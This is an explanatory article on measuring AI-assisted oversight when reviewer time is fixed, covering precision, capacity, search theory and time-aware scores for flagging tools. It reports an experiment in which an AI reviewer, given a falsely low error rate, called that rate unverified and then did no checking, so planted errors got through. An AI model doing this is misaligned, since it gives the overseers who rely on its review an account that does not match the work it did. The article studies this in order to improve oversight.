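# Measuring AI-assisted oversight under a fixed budget of human attention

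## Why reviewer time changes what counts as a good oversight tool

AI-assisted oversight is the use of AI tools to help people check work, such as computer code, medical images, posts on a social platform or the output of another AI system. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as the extent to which a person understands a process and exercises informed control over it, for instance by reviewing outputs for errors. Understanding and control both take time. The attention budget is the total reviewer time available for a batch of work, or for a week or a month, and a tool cannot increase it.

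When reviewers have a fixed amount of time, a tool can find more problems and still leave them catching fewer. Someone has to confirm or dismiss everything it flags, and time spent dismissing false alarms leaves less time for finding real problems.

Oversight tools do three jobs, and many products combine them. The first is flagging, which means marking an item, or a place in it, as needing a person's attention. Comments from an automated code reviewer, marks on an X-ray and security alerts are all flags. A false flag points to no problem worth acting on, and a flag's handling time is how many minutes a reviewer takes to confirm or dismiss it. The second job is triage, in which the tool scores each item and the scores determine which items people review, in what order, or how many people look at each. Deferral is a form of triage in which the AI settles some items itself and passes the rest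 to a person. The third job is supplying evidence, such as search results or a relevant quotation, and leaving the judgment to the reviewer.

Flagging, ranking and supplying evidence fail in different ways. A false flag wastes reviewers' time, a bad ranking places a problem where nobody will review it, and misleading evidence leads a reviewer to the wrong verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used one fact-checking model for both triage and evidence. They kept the model's rating where its confidence was high and had people rate the remaining sentences, some with the model's help. Raters who saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence tended to over-rely on it, accepting its output where independent checking would have shown it wrong. Showing only search results and excerpts did not have that effect. A good score on one job is therefore weak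 evidence that the same model will do well on another.

### Scalable and amplified oversight

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the question arose because developers train models partly on human ratings of their outputs. A rater who misses an error teaches the model that the error is acceptable. Researchers usually call this problem *scalable oversight*, but they have defined the term in two ways. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it as the ability to supervise models effectively "given limited resources and bandwidth", and lists lack of time, attention and care among the reasons that human ratings go wrong. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at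 most of the skills a task needs. In that paper's trial, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did better on two question-answering tests than either the model or the people alone.

Having too much to check is a different problem from having work that is too hard to check. For the second problem, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use the term *amplified oversight*. It refers to the goal of a judgment as good as a person would reach who understood all the reasons behind an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Jain and colleagues explain that the name was changed because "scalable" could also refer to covering a large number of inputs. The newer term thus leaves out volume, and the reviewer in its definition has unlimited time. Shah and colleagues address real reviewers' limited time separately,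 by having a monitor that is cheap to run look at everything and escalate the most suspicious or unclear cases to more expensive ones.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before the output goes beyond what experts can understand. Reports from mid-2026 fit that view. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described models taking on tasks of 12 to 16 hours, and human code review as the constraint inside the company. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Adding an AI reviewer may not be enough. In a survey of 2,590 developers at one large company, Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review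 Practices*, found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. This doesn't show that AI review has no effect, because the teams under most pressure may be the most likely to adopt it.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 items, 10 contain a real problem. The base rate, the share of items with a real problem before any tool has looked, is therefore 1%. A tool checks all 1,000 items and flags 9 of the 10 bad ones, so its recall, the share of all real problems that the tool alone catches, is 90%. It also flags 5% of the 990 good items (its false-positive rate), which produces about 50 false flags.

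The reviewer now has about 59 flags, of which 9 are correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 15%. The other 85% or so are wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 5%, because the 5% applies to a very large number of good items and the 90% to a very small number of bad ones.

If b is the base rate, r the tool's recall and f its false-positive rate, then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

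Recall and the false-positive rate describe the tool, while the base rate belongs to the work. The same tool can be useful in one place and a nuisance in another without any change to the tool itself. With recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%, a batch of 10,000 items gives the following:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
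| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | about 500 | 0.2% |

From the second row to the last, the reviewer's workload falls by about a seventh, but the number of real problems in it falls by 99%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the base rate, which means about 0.9% when one item in a hundred is bad and about 0.09% when one in a thousand is.

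The classic statement of this argument is a computer security paper, Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. It begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each of which touches ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 relate to an intrusion. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% only reduces that share to 58%, so false alarms matter far more than recall. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are real.

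Axelsson assumed that his installation had one security officer, who also had other duties. He believed that with so few real alarms among the false ones, the officer would soon learn to ignore them all. That prediction was a conjecture and the log volumes were assumptions, but the arithmetic does not depend on either and applies to any search for rare problems.

### The capacity condition

Precision measures the quality of the flags, but reviewers also need enough time to check them. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time needed per proper review, and C is the reviewer time available. If a proper review takes 6 minutes, the 1,000 items above need 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. A reviewer with two hours can properly review 20 of them. If those 20 are picked at random, there is about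 a one in five chance that they include a bad item.

A flagging tool lets the reviewer work through flags instead of every item. If each flag also takes 6 minutes to handle, the 59 flags need almost six hours. That is far less than 100 hours, but still three times what the reviewer has.

When the condition fails, either coverage or depth suffers. The reviewer may handle only 20 of the 59 flags and find about 3 of the 9 real problems, while nobody opens the rest. Or the reviewer may open all 59 and give each about two minutes. Research cited by Naito offers some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. Patent examiners whose promotions cut their hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

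A shortage of reviewer time may instead cause delay, if reviewers check every item without rushing and let the unfinished work wait. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. If a team has a backlog of 1,000 items and finishes 20 a day, the wait is 50 working days. If work keeps arriving faster than the team clears it, the wait grows without limit.

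Of the three, lost depth is probably the hardest to notice. An organisation learns about the errors its reviewers detect, so when reviewers hurry and detect a smaller share, the count of known errors can fall, which looks like improvement, even as more errors get through. A growing queue is easier to see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in advance. Once the load passes that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority AI agents or bring in more reviewers, so that reviewers don't have to spend less time on each decision.

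Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. A tool that makes each reviewer faster narrows the gap, but may not do so for long if the work keeps growing. In Naito's model, with load growing 30% a year and capacity otherwise flat, doubling capacity postpones the point of overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and he applies the model to places such as patent offices and courts, where anybody can submit. In a hospital department with a stable caseload, a faster reviewer might well keep up.

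### What accuracy, recall and the ROC curve leave out

Developers usually report a tool's quality using measures that leave out reviewer time. One of these, accuracy, is the share of all items that a tool classifies correctly, and it is a poor measure when problems are rare. The tool in the example classifies about 95% of the 1,000 items correctly, but a tool that never flags anything would classify about 99% correctly.

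Accuracy can be misleading even when errors are common. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the system reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether a kidney injury followed a CT scan. A policy then accepts each answer or sends it to a clinician. Without review, two of the systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% reliability, the slightly more accurate one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. The amount of review needed depends on how well the policy can pick out the wrong answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

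The tool's recall also doesn't account for the time it takes to review its flags. Suppose a second tool catches only 7 of the 10 bad items but flags just 1% of the good ones. It produces about 17 flags, and at 6 minutes each, the reviewer can check them all in under two hours and confirm 7 real problems. With the 90% tool, the reviewer confirmed about 3 in two hours. The useful measure is recall at budget, the share of all real problems that the reviewer with the tool has confirmed when the attention budget runs out. For a two-hour budget, it is 70% with the second tool and about 30% with the 90% tool, assuming that the flags come in no particular order and the reviewer judges each one correctly. With six hours, the reviewer confirms 9 problems using the 90% tool and 7 using the second, so which tool is better depends on the budget.

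In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that they accepted somewhat lower recall in OpenAI's automated code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. They also weighed the expected benefit of a finding against the effort of verifying it.

Gaining the last few points of recall can add many false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined language models that check other models' work, with and without a detailed record of the steps those models took. Seeing the record cut the checkers' miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised their false alarms from 39% to 60% of correct work. On 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the record is worth using only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Half is a very high base rate. If the same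 error rates held with 10 flawed items in 1,000, a miss would have to be almost 1,500 times as bad.

Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user sets the threshold above which the tool flags an item. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the tool's recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Researchers often summarize it with the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect tool gives 1.

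The area under the ROC curve averages over many thresholds that flag more items than a reviewer has time to check. With time for 20 items out of 1,000, a reviewer can only reach false-positive rates up to about 2%, so the other 98% of the horizontal axis represents workloads that will never happen. A tool that ranks 5 of the 10 bad items at the top and scatters the other 5 at random has an area of 0.75, and so does a tool that spreads all 10 evenly through the top half. A reviewer who checks the top 20 finds 5 bad items with the first tool and, on average, fewer than one with the second. The area also doesn't account for handling time, so a flag that takes ten seconds to dismiss counts the same as one that takes half an hour.

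## How to spend a fixed number of review minutes

A flag is worth checking if the harm that the check is likely to prevent outweighs its cost. For OpenAI's automated code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues expressed the value of showing someone a finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The reviewer spends time verifying a flag whether or not it is correct, because they can't tell until they have checked it. The last term covers any damage a false flag does beyond the time spent checking it, such as an unnecessary change to working code.

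Let p be the chance that the flag is correct, S the cost saved, V the verification cost and F the extra cost of a false flag, with all three costs in minutes. The flag is worth showing if pS − V − (1 − p)F is more than zero, which is the same as

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a missed bug takes 120 minutes to fix later, a flag takes 6 minutes to check, and a false flag wastes another 4. A flag is then worth checking if the chance that it is correct is above 10/124, or about 8%, so a reviewer should accept up to about eleven false flags for each correct one. This threshold rises to 42% if the bug would take only 20 minutes to fix later, and falls to 0.8% if it would take 20 hours.

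When checking a flag takes longer than the problem is worth, the threshold is above 100%, and even a flag that is certain to be correct isn't worth showing. Trębacz and colleagues make this point about style comments, using the example of a typo in a personal research notebook. They also want users to be able to adjust how much the reviewer reports, which makes sense because S and F depend on the project as well as the tool.

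The threshold applies to each flag separately, so a tool's average precision can be above it even when many of its flags are below it. The 90% tool in the earlier example produced 59 flags with a precision of 15%, well above the 8% threshold. But suppose 10 of those flags each had a 60% chance of being correct and the other 49 each had a 6% chance. Each of the 49 would take about 2.6 minutes more of the reviewer's time than it saved, so the reviewer would do better without them, even though about three of them point to real problems.

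S should include only harm that would happen without the flag. If an automatic test would catch the same bug an hour later, the flag prevents very little harm.

### The price of a reviewer's minute

The 8% threshold treats a minute of review as worth one minute of later work. That is too low when reviewers have more worthwhile flags than they can check, because a minute spent on one flag is no longer available for another. In this hypothetical queue, all four flags pass the single-flag test (for simplicity, false flags do no further damage):

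| Flag | Chance correct | Harm if missed | Time to check | Expected harm prevented | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hole | 10% | 3,000 min | 30 min | 300 min | 10 |
| Crash | 40% | 240 min | 12 min | 96 min | 8 |
| Wrong total | 60% | 60 min | 5 min | 36 min | 7.2 |
| Misleading label | 95% | 10 min | 2 min | 9.5 min | 4.8 |

A reviewer with 47 minutes who works down the last column can check the first three flags and prevent 432 minutes of expected harm. A reviewer who starts with the flags most likely to be correct checks the bottom three in 19 minutes and then has too little time for the security hole. That order prevents about 142 minutes of expected harm.

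Flags should be ranked by harm prevented per minute of checking because this ranking shows when moving review time from one flag to another would prevent more harm. Suppose a plan includes a flag that prevents 5 minutes of harm per minute of checking and leaves out one that prevents 8. Each minute moved from the first to the second prevents 3 more minutes of harm. Such swaps can improve the plan until every flag in it prevents at least as much harm per minute as every flag outside it.

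The plan's cut-off is therefore the value per minute of the last flag included. When there are many small flags, this is also the value of one more minute of reviewer time, λ. The test for a single flag then becomes p > (λV + F) / (S + F). At λ = 5, the flag that needed an 8% chance of being correct now needs 27%. Because λ rises when reviewers are busier, a tool set up for a quiet week will show too many flags in a busy one.

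Richardson (1986) proves in *Search Theory* that a planner can divide time among tasks using a single positive rate of value per minute. The planner gives each task the number of minutes that maximises its value minus the rate times those minutes. No other plan has a higher total of this difference, so no plan that takes the same time or less has a higher total value. To fit a particular budget, the planner raises or lowers the rate until the plan uses exactly the time available.

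How much a minute of the team's time is worth also depends on the workload. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that receives tasks at random and reviews AI drafts of some of them. Other things equal, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. That ratio is 4 when the team is 80% busy and 19 when it is 95% busy. Each minute of review delays everything behind it in the queue, so the best response to congestion is to check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on each. But in the model, some missed errors come back to the same team as repairs, which adds to the congestion. A busy team should therefore include those repairs in S, and value the time they take at the higher rate that applies when it is busy, or it will skip too many checks.

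Preventing harm also depends on whether the reviewer can do anything about a problem. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked 720 answers for review in two ways. Half of the answers were wrong. The first ranking used only the estimated risk that an answer was wrong. The second multiplied that risk by how serious the error was and how easily someone could correct it from the available evidence. When the review capacity was 144 answers, nearly all the answers selected by either ranking were wrong. About 43 of those wrong answers were fixable under the first ranking and about 102 under the second.

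The second ranking left more harm unreviewed when Park and colleagues weighted each error by its seriousness, because several of the more serious kinds were hard to fix. Their measure of success also didn't count blocking a wrong answer, which a reviewer can often do without knowing the right one. The study had no human reviewers, and in its main tests every answer used the same amount of the review budget, so it supports considering fixability but provides little evidence about dividing by minutes.

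Ranking by value per minute can fail badly when tasks are large compared with the budget. Suppose a reviewer has one hour left. A 2-minute flag would prevent 24 minutes of expected harm, or 12 per minute of review, and a 60-minute investigation would prevent 600, or 10 per minute. The flag ranks first, and reviewing it leaves too little time for the investigation. The usual remedy is to compare the ranked plan with the best single task and choose whichever is worth more. According to *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (2026), this always achieves at least about 43% of the value of the best possible plan. When each flag takes only a small part of the budget, ranking alone does much better, because it loses at most the value of the first flag that didn't fit.

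Flags can also overlap. Ten of them may come from one broken function, and after a reviewer has confirmed the first, the other nine add little. Recalculating the value of the remaining flags after each choice accounts for this overlap. The 43% guarantee still holds with this change, except when flags are informative only in combination, such as two odd log entries that indicate a break-in only when read together.

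### Where to search, and for how long

A flag gives the reviewer something definite to confirm or dismiss. Unaided search (looking for problems that no flag points to) has no obvious end, so the reviewer must decide when to stop. Bernard Koopman and his colleagues worked on a similar question during the Second World War, when the US Navy used planes and ships to look for submarines.

Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, who directed the wartime group, derives Koopman's basic law from a series of brief glimpses. If each glimpse has the same small chance g of revealing the target, the chance that n glimpses all miss it is (1 − g)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−ng). The chance of finding a problem within t minutes, if there is one, is therefore

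1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a problem that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, the chance is 63% after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

Morse reports that the law roughly fits people looking for a book on randomly ordered shelves, at 100 to 200 books a minute. They often stop to check titles that turn out to be wrong, which slows the search but doesn't change the shape of the curve. An orderly searcher who covers every spot exactly once and always recognises the target is certain to find it in the time a random search takes to reach a 63% chance.

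*The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) covers how to divide a limited amount of searching. Morse gives a version for separate sites, any number of which may contain a target, and it fits a batch of items for review. Suppose an item has a chance p of containing a defect. Judged before the search begins, the chance that it will still hold an undiscovered defect after t minutes is p × e^(−t/κ). The expected rate of discovery is that chance divided by κ, so it starts at p/κ per minute and falls to (p/κ)e^(−t/κ). A plan made in advance should give each minute to the item with the highest expected rate. The reviewer therefore starts with the most suspicious items and stays with them until their rate has fallen to that of the next group. An item gets no time if its starting rate is below the rate that the reviewed items have reached when the minutes run out.

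Suppose a batch has 10 items with a 20% chance of a defect and 90 items with a 1% chance. It contains 2.9 defects on average. The mean search time is 5 minutes, and the reviewer has 100 minutes.

- Spending 1 minute on every item gives an 18% chance of finding each defect, so the reviewer finds about 0.53 defects.
- Spending 10 minutes on each of the 10 suspicious items, and nothing on the rest, gives an 86% chance of finding each defect in those ten. The reviewer finds about 1.73 defects.

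Recall at budget rises from 18% to about 60% with the same reviewer and the same 100 minutes. Even at the end of the plan, the expected rate on a suspicious item is 0.0054 defects per minute, compared with 0.002 at the start of reviewing one of the other 90 items. At that rate, adding review time would find about one more defect every three hours. The 90 items should get some attention only when the budget exceeds about 150 minutes.

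Concentrating the search on high-scored items depends on the scores being right. If the scores carried no information and every item had a 2.9% chance of a defect, a reviewer who concentrated would find on average only 0.25 defects, fewer than by spreading the time evenly. The reviewer would also have no way to discover the mistake, because they would never open the other 90 items. Moving 10 of the 100 minutes to the low-scored items helps guard against this, and if the scores are right, it lowers the expected number of defects found only from 1.73 to 1.69.

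The exponential law is an approximation. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered it fairly realistic for many military searches but not for some others, and extended Koopman's method to other detection curves. Bartolucci and Vivo use a curve that levels off, because some errors may be impossible to find by review alone. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that two drugs interact will not notice a dangerous prescription by looking at it longer. Search theorists also had trouble with false targets, which use up time before the searcher can dismiss them, and Richardson still listed these among the unsolved problems in 1986.

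### How long to check an AI's draft

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies Koopman's law to a person checking an AI-written draft. The draft contains a defect with probability q. If the checker finds the defect, repairing it takes R minutes. If the checker misses it, someone, often another person, loses c minutes later. The checker wants to minimize the expected total time, including the time lost later.

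After t minutes, one more minute of checking saves q(c − R)/κ × e^(−t/κ) minutes on average. The checker should stop when that falls to 1, which happens at

t = κ ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R)

If the draft's error rate is below q₀, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. In Lijo's example, the mean search time is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed defect costs 600, so q₀ is about 0.85%. The formulas then give the following:

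| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Drafts that still have a defect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

As the AI improves from 30% errors to 1%, the checker saves time, but the finished work gets no better (last column). This is because a good checker checks better drafts less, which cancels out the improvement. An organisation can let fewer defects through by making them easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source. Halving the mean search time halves q₀, and with it the share of defects that escape.

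This result depends on the assumptions. If the checker stops as soon as a defect turns up, the share that escapes is not constant but rises somewhat as the drafts improve, from 0.60% at an error rate of 30% to 0.84% at 2%. The logarithm also depends on Koopman's law. The model allows one defect per draft and no false alarms, so it leaves out the time false alarms would waste.

Lijo values a minute of checking at one minute. For a team whose time has a higher value λ, the same calculation gives q₀ = λκ/(c − λR). At λ = 5, q₀ rises to about 4.5%, and the best checking time for drafts with a 10% error rate falls from 12.3 minutes to 3.9. More defects get through, but the team spends the saved minutes where they prevent more harm.

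The checker also needs to know the error rate. Suppose a checker believes it is a tenth of its true value and sets the checking time accordingly. In the example, each draft takes about 12 minutes less, repairs included. But ten times as many defects escape, and once the later losses from them are counted, the checker is 33.5 minutes worse off per draft. In general, believing the error rate to be m times too low loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided the checker still does some checking. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten loses only 7 minutes. Anyone who times the checkers without counting what they miss will conclude that the over-trusting one is more efficient. Lijo proves that over-trust never makes the work slower or better under any detection curve, not just Koopman's law.

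Justifying an end to checks takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone must check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a similar choice in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. They find that a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly switch the best choice from doing the task alone to delegating it, with or without checks.

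### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from companies' financial filings. Some briefs contained a seeded defect, an error planted on purpose, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 10 hours lost. With those values, a full check is better than none if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

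When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three quarters of reviews, and at 10% or higher it made all nine in every review. This result supports the formula's prediction that checking increases with the error rate, but not its prediction that the increase is gradual. The pattern looks more like the abrupt switches in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's analysis.

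Lijo then gave the reviewer model 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. The model made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. At the stated times per lookup and per missed error, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. Warning the model to treat the claimed rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

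In all 20 reviews in which the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. It missed only errors it had never looked for. If that is typical of AI reviewers, giving them an accurate error rate or requiring a minimum number of lookups would help more than training them to recognise errors better.

The experiment is weak evidence about human reviewers. Lijo wrote the costs into the instructions, and the model calculated from them. Human reviewers seldom have such numbers, and they judge a tool from experience rather than from one stated rate. Nine lookups always gave the model a definite answer, but people get tired and can miss something even when they read a whole document carefully. The experiment also tested only one reviewer model, and seeded defects may be easier to catch than natural ones. It shows that a false belief about reliability can be enough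 to make checking faster and worse, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in a human team.

### How bad is a miss compared with a false alarm?

Whether a tool is judged useful can depend entirely on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five language models judged restaurant recommendations for 19 requests. Each recommendation either met all the user's criteria or broke one, and the models could always see customer reviews that exposed the fault. Some recommendations came with a record of checks that another model had supposedly made.

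The record made the judges more suspicious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, while d′, a standard measure of this ability, stayed roughly the same. Adding the record had much the same effect as lowering the threshold at which a tool flags an item.

Per 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the record removes all 7 misses but raises false alarms from 195 to 300. Whether these same results make the record look useful depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the record raises the weighted total from 202 to 300 and looks clearly harmful. If a miss is 15 times as bad, the break-even point given earlier, the totals are equal. If it is 30 times as bad, the record lowers the total from 405 to 300 and looks clearly useful. If a false alarm takes 6 minutes to clear up, the record is worth having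 only when a miss is worse than losing an hour and a half.

That comparison assumes somebody has time to deal with all the false alarms. Suppose people have 40 hours to check rejections and each takes 6 minutes, so they can check 400. Without the record, 72% of rejections are correct and they confirm about 287 flawed recommendations, but with it, 62.5% are correct and they confirm 250. The extra false alarms take up time they could have spent confirming real flaws, so in this case the record does harm however bad a miss is.

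Some improvements avoid the trade-off. In about 60% of false alarms, the judge's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant cut false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three models most prone to them, when tested with the most elaborate record, and detection stayed high. However, the study's 15-to-1 figure comes from a setting where the decisive evidence was always in view. The judges missed almost nothing even without the record, so it could prevent very few misses. It might prevent more where faults are harder to see.

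### When nobody can agree on the price of a miss

Some people will object that harms such as a missed tumour or a wrongly deleted post can't be expressed in minutes. An evaluator can avoid choosing a price by reporting the one at which the decision would change. The inequality for a single flag gives such a break-even price if it is solved for S:

S > (V + (1 − p)F) / p

If a flag has a 2% chance of being correct, takes 6 minutes to check, and does 4 minutes of damage when it is wrong, it is worth checking only if the problem would cause more than about 500 minutes of harm, or roughly a day's work. People who would never agree on exactly how much harm a security hole does may still agree that it is more than that.

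Lijo proposes the same approach for a whole tool, dividing the minutes it saves per task by the increase in the share of tasks that end with a defect. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defects per hundred tasks saves 600 minutes for each additional defect, so it is worth using only if a defect does less harm than losing 600 minutes. Health economists similarly report a treatment's cost per unit of health gained and leave others to decide whether that is too much.

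Lijo calculates a break-even time for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a task because AI handled it badly and gave it to management consultants. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 for those without AI, but reached the right answer only 60% of the time, against 84.5%. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 0.245 drop in accuracy gives a break-even time of about 47 minutes. Using the AI made sense only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that, which seems unlikely for advice that a client is going to act on.

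To rank items by harm prevented per minute of review, a team only has to decide how bad the harms are relative to each other, for example that a security hole is 50 times as bad as a wrong total. It doesn't need to give each harm an absolute value, because the budget determines the cut-off, which is the minimum harm a review must prevent per minute to be included, in whatever units the team has chosen. The relative weights can still be controversial, and some duties allow no trade-offs, as when the law requires a person to review every case of a certain kind. A team can set aside the minutes for those cases first and rank everything else. The cut-off in the remaining queue then shows how much other harm the team could have prevented with each minute it set aside.

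## Scores that count reviewer time

Suppose a team has to check 1,000 items, 50 of which contain one defect each, and can choose between two flagging tools. Tool A raises 80 flags, of which 40 are correct. Tool B raises 50, of which 30 are correct. A reviewer needs 5 minutes to confirm a correct flag from either tool. A's false flags take 12 minutes each to dismiss, perhaps because they concern how distant parts of a program interact, while B's take 3.

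A is better on the usual measures. Measured as a tool alone, it has 80% recall, against 60% for B. B has higher precision, at 60% against 50%, but A's F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), is 0.615, against 0.600 for B.

Handling all of A's flags takes 40 × 5 + 40 × 12 = 680 minutes. Handling all of B's takes 210. A reviewer with 300 minutes can handle about 35 of A's flags and confirms about 18 defects. With B, the same reviewer confirms 30 defects and has 90 minutes left.

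These figures assume that the flags come in no particular order, that each correct flag points to a different defect, and that the reviewer works at a steady speed and judges every flag correctly. They also assume that the reviewer uses the spare time to search unaided and finds one defect an hour.

### Confirmed problems per reviewer-hour

The simplest score that includes time is

confirmed problems per hour = 60 × problems confirmed / minutes spent

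Defects confirmed per hour is an easy score to collect because it requires only the number of confirmed defects and the time spent reviewing, not the number of problems the reviewer missed. A reviewer who handles all the flags confirms 3.5 defects an hour with A and 8.6 with B.

The score depends on precision (P) and on how long reviewers take to handle correct and false flags. If a correct flag takes T minutes and a false one takes D, each confirmed problem takes T + D(1 − P)/P minutes on average. That is 17 minutes for A and 7 for B.

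A rate per hour favours easy finds. A tool that correctly flagged ten misspelled labels and nothing else, taking one minute each to review, would score 60 an hour and leave 40 of the 50 defects in place. A team judged on this rate would score best by confirming the obvious problems and then stopping. The rate should also count only distinct problems, because overlapping flags would otherwise inflate it.

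The rate is an average, so it can hide how little the last flags contribute. A finds 10 more defects than B but takes 470 more minutes, which is about 1.3 extra defects an hour and barely better than unaided search. If unaided search found more than 1.3 defects an hour, a reviewer with plenty of time would find more defects by handling B's flags and then searching unaided than by using A.

### Recall at budget

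Recall at budget is the share of all real problems that the reviewer confirms in time, so it accounts for misses. It is harder to measure because someone has to find or estimate the problems that everyone missed. At 300 minutes, recall at budget is 35% with A and 63% with B, counting the one or two defects that the reviewer finds by searching in the spare 90 minutes. A reviewer with no tool reaches 10%.

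With more time, the order changes:

| Reviewer minutes | Confirmed with A | Confirmed with B | Confirmed with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.5 (7%) | 8.6 (17%) | 1 (2%) |
| 210 | 12.4 (25%) | 30 (60%) | 3.5 (7%) |
| 300 | 17.6 (35%) | 31.5 (63%) | 5 (10%) |
| 480 | 28.2 (56%) | 34.5 (69%) | 8 (16%) |
| 629 | 37 (74%) | 37 (74%) | 10.5 (21%) |
| 680 | 40 (80%) | 37.8 (76%) | 11.3 (23%) |

A reviewer using A confirms t/17 defects in t minutes. One using B has confirmed 30 by minute 210 and then adds one an hour, for a total of 30 + (t − 210)/60. The totals are equal at about 629 minutes. If the reviewer using B stopped after the last flag, A would catch up at 510 minutes. The true crossing point probably lies between 510 and 629 minutes, because unaided search slows down as defects run out.

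Again, which tool is better depends on the budget. A single recall-at-budget figure can therefore mislead readers who have more or less time than the reviewers in the test, so the whole curve of recall against minutes is worth publishing. The area under that curve is a poor substitute because it averages over budgets that a given team doesn't have.

The curve also depends on the order of the flags. If A could put its 40 correct flags first, the reviewer would confirm them all in 200 minutes, and A would easily beat B at 300. A could match B at 300 minutes with a less accurate ordering, in which about 73% of the first 43 flags were correct, compared with 50% in random order. A developer who can't make a tool's false flags quicker to dismiss may still be able to move them to the end of the queue.

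Comparing tools at an equal workload can make a difference in ROC area easier to interpret. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models that predict which patients will return to hospital, one with laboratory results (ROC area 0.85) and one without (0.73). In the simulation, both sent providers roughly the same number of patients, but the model with laboratory results predicted far more of the readmissions and saved more money.

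### Weighting problems by severity

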